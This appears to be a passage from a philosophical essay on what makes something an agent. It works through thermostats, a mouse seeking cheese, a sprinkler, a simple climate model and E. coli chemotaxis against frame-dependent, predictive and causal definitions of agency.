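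In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that all judgements about agency depend on such choices. They start from four conditions, based largely on the work of Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. Whether something meets each condition depends on what they call a reference frame.

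We can draw a thermostat's boundary around the device alone or include the heater, just as we can treat a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we put in the model. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. We also have to decide what counts as adapting. A thermostat turns the heater on at 17 degrees and off at 23, so its output changes with the temperature, but it always follows the same rule.

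Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. Even if they are right that agency depends on a frame, it need not be a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. Similarly, once we decide to test the thermostat alone and to count only changes in its rule, anyone who rewires the heater will get the same result. "Arbitrary" also seems too strong, because some frames are more useful for predicting what a system will do. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive power.

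### Predicting by purposes

Dennett counted a system as an agent if treating it as one is useful for predicting what it will do. He distinguished three ways of making such predictions. We take the physical stance when we work out how the metal in a thermostat will bend. We take the design stance when we assume that the thermostat will work as its makers intended. We take the intentional stance when we ask what it would do if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed that the room was at 17.

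MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's test into a measure. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who supposes that the mouse wants the cheese, but is not perfectly reliable, can give the two directions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The mouse's score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to what it does:

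0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0, so on this measure agency, or at least this part of it, is a matter of degree.

We can apply the same measure to the ordinary thermostat, taking its goal to be keeping the room close to 20 degrees. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at 17 or 23 degrees. The thermostat always makes the better choice, so it scores 0.69. After the rewiring it always makes the worse choice but still scores 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for consistently defeating a goal as for consistently achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version with a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, which would give the rewired thermostat −0.69. Neither version requires the thermostat to adapt, so a system can be highly goal-directed on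 this measure without being an agent on Kenton's definition.

How well a goal predicts behaviour also depends on the conditions. Assuming that CoinRun agents wanted the coin predicted their behaviour well during training, but not after researchers moved the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing predictions under interventions might distinguish true goals from goals that merely correlate with them. A follower of Dennett who accepts this has to know how a system would behave under different conditions, which is also what Kenton and colleagues ask.

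### Reasons of one's own

On the standard theory of action, an agent must actually have beliefs and desires and act because of them, so it is not enough that ascribing them to the agent is useful. *Agency from a causal perspective* says that goal-directed agents have preferences or act as if they do, which leaves room for both the standard theory and the view that useful ascription is enough. Its example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green.

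Suppose Jones's neighbour has a sprinkler controlled by a moisture sensor. On most days it comes on at the same times as Jones's, and we can predict both by supposing that something wants green grass. Now somebody puts weedkiller in both water tanks and leaves a note on each. Jones reads his note and leaves his sprinkler off, while the sensor turns the neighbour's on. A more elaborate device could detect the grass turning yellow and stop watering, but only after damaging some of it.

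Jones can also decide that green grass matters less than saving water in a drought. Someone who thinks an agent must have its own reasons will say that Jones has a reason, while the device only behaves as if it had one. Dennett can reply that Jones's wider abilities make it much more useful to ascribe beliefs to him than to the device. This explains why we treat them differently, but it does not persuade someone who thinks Jones would have his reasons even if nobody found it useful to mention them.

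### A world without emissions

A climate model seems to show that something can represent an alternative without being an agent of any kind. Suppose a very simple one has a single equation for how much the world has warmed since before industrialisation:

T = 3 × log₂(C/280) + U

T is the warming in degrees, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and U covers everything else, such as volcanic dust. In this model, C would have stayed at 280 without emissions, and each doubling of C adds 3 degrees. If C is 420 and T is 1.5, the rise in C accounts for about 1.75 degrees of warming, so U is −0.25. To work out what would have happened without emissions, the program keeps U at −0.25 and sets C to 280. T is then −0.25, so the world would have been about 1.75 degrees cooler.

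The program does not pursue a cooler climate or any other goal. If someone wired up the computer so that printing a figure above 1 cut off its power, the program would still print 1.75. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure of goal-directedness is zero for any goal a system cannot affect, which includes a cooler climate as long as nobody acts on the program's results. They also warn that every deterministic system can get the highest possible score for a goal defined by its own outputs, so a high score for the goal of printing 1.75 would not distinguish this program from other deterministic systems.

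The best objection is that a system represents something only if it uses a state because of what that state stands for, and printing a number is not using it. The scientists who cite the 1.75 in an argument for a carbon tax do use it, and they are agents. This objection is good against a program that only prints, but weaker against a larger model in which the simulated temperature determines how much simulated ice melts, and the ice determines how much sunlight is reflected. Each step in that model uses an earlier result in place of a real temperature or a real ice sheet.

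A critic can reply that these steps are about ice only because the programmers wanted a forecast. But the programmers' purposes do not make the program an agent, any more than a mapmaker's purposes make a map one. If meaning derived from people's purposes is enough for representation, the climate model is a counterexample to the claim that whatever represents an alternative must itself be an agent, though not to the weaker claim that the representation must depend on some agent, such as the programmers.

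### Swimming towards sugar

Some bacteria seem to be the opposite case. *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar has risen over the last few seconds. Suppose a bacterium in a narrow tube swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last on average 2 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. An average run then takes it 40 micrometres closer in the right direction or 20 micrometres farther away in the wrong one. It gradually approaches the sugar, even though each tumble is equally likely to point it either way.

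The magnetic bacteria that Shea excludes still align with a magnetic field when dead, whereas a dead *E. coli* does not swim toward sugar. A living *E. coli* regulates its movements in a way that helps keep it alive, which fits Barandiaran's idea of minimal agency. But it compares the present concentration of sugar with a recent one, and it has actually encountered both.

This account of the bacterium's swimming does not require it to compare alternatives. The most serious objection is that carrying on when the sugar is increasing amounts to treating a tumble as the worse option, and a state can represent something without resembling a picture or a sentence. But suppose the sugar is rising and the bacterium carries on, although a tumble would have pointed it towards a much richer patch. It has missed an opportunity, yet its internal state correctly registered that the sugar was rising. To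 say that it also misrepresented the tumble, we would need a state that could be wrong about the tumble while being right about the sugar, and the account does not require one.

But the bacterium may not be an agent on Kenton's definition. If an experimenter replaced the sugar with a harmful substance that had the same effect on its sensors, the bacterium would swim towards it. Its descendants might evolve to avoid the substance, but the bacterium itself would not adapt. The thermostat that reverses its own rule is a better example for anyone who accepts that definition, because it adapts to a change in what its actions do. Like the bacterium, though, it responds only to what has happened.

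### Defining each by the other

Suppose we define an intervention as something like what a free agent could do, and an agent as something that would adapt under certain interventions. To decide whether a rusted catch that keeps an umbrella shut counts as an intervention, we would first need to know what an agent is, which in turn requires knowing what an intervention is. The definitions are therefore viciously circular if they are meant to explain both concepts to someone who has neither.

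But nobody has to accept both definitions. Kenton and colleagues use Pearl's definition of an intervention as the replacement of an equation, which does not mention agents. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* also starts with causality and uses it to explain intent, harm and counterfactuals. Woodward's definitions of "cause" and "intervention" still depend on each other, but neither depends on agents.

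Menzies and Price can also avoid the circle, because they think we know from experience what acting is and need no definition of it. Their free agent is someone who makes choices, not merely a device that adapts, so the two definitions use "agent" in different senses. Price's later project is also compatible with Kenton's definition, since our ancestors could adapt to the effects of their actions before they had a concept of cause.

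The requirement that the mouse become aware of each change could also make the definition circular, though less obviously. If awareness means having beliefs about what one's actions would do, the definition assumes much of what it was supposed to explain. Repeated trials avoid this, because the experimenter only has to wait until the mouse's behaviour settles. But the result may then depend on how long she waits. After five minutes, the thermostat with the reversing part still looks no different from an ordinary one, but after ten it adapts. Over a few years, even ordinary thermostats could count as adapting, because the manufacturer may redesign them for heaters that cool.
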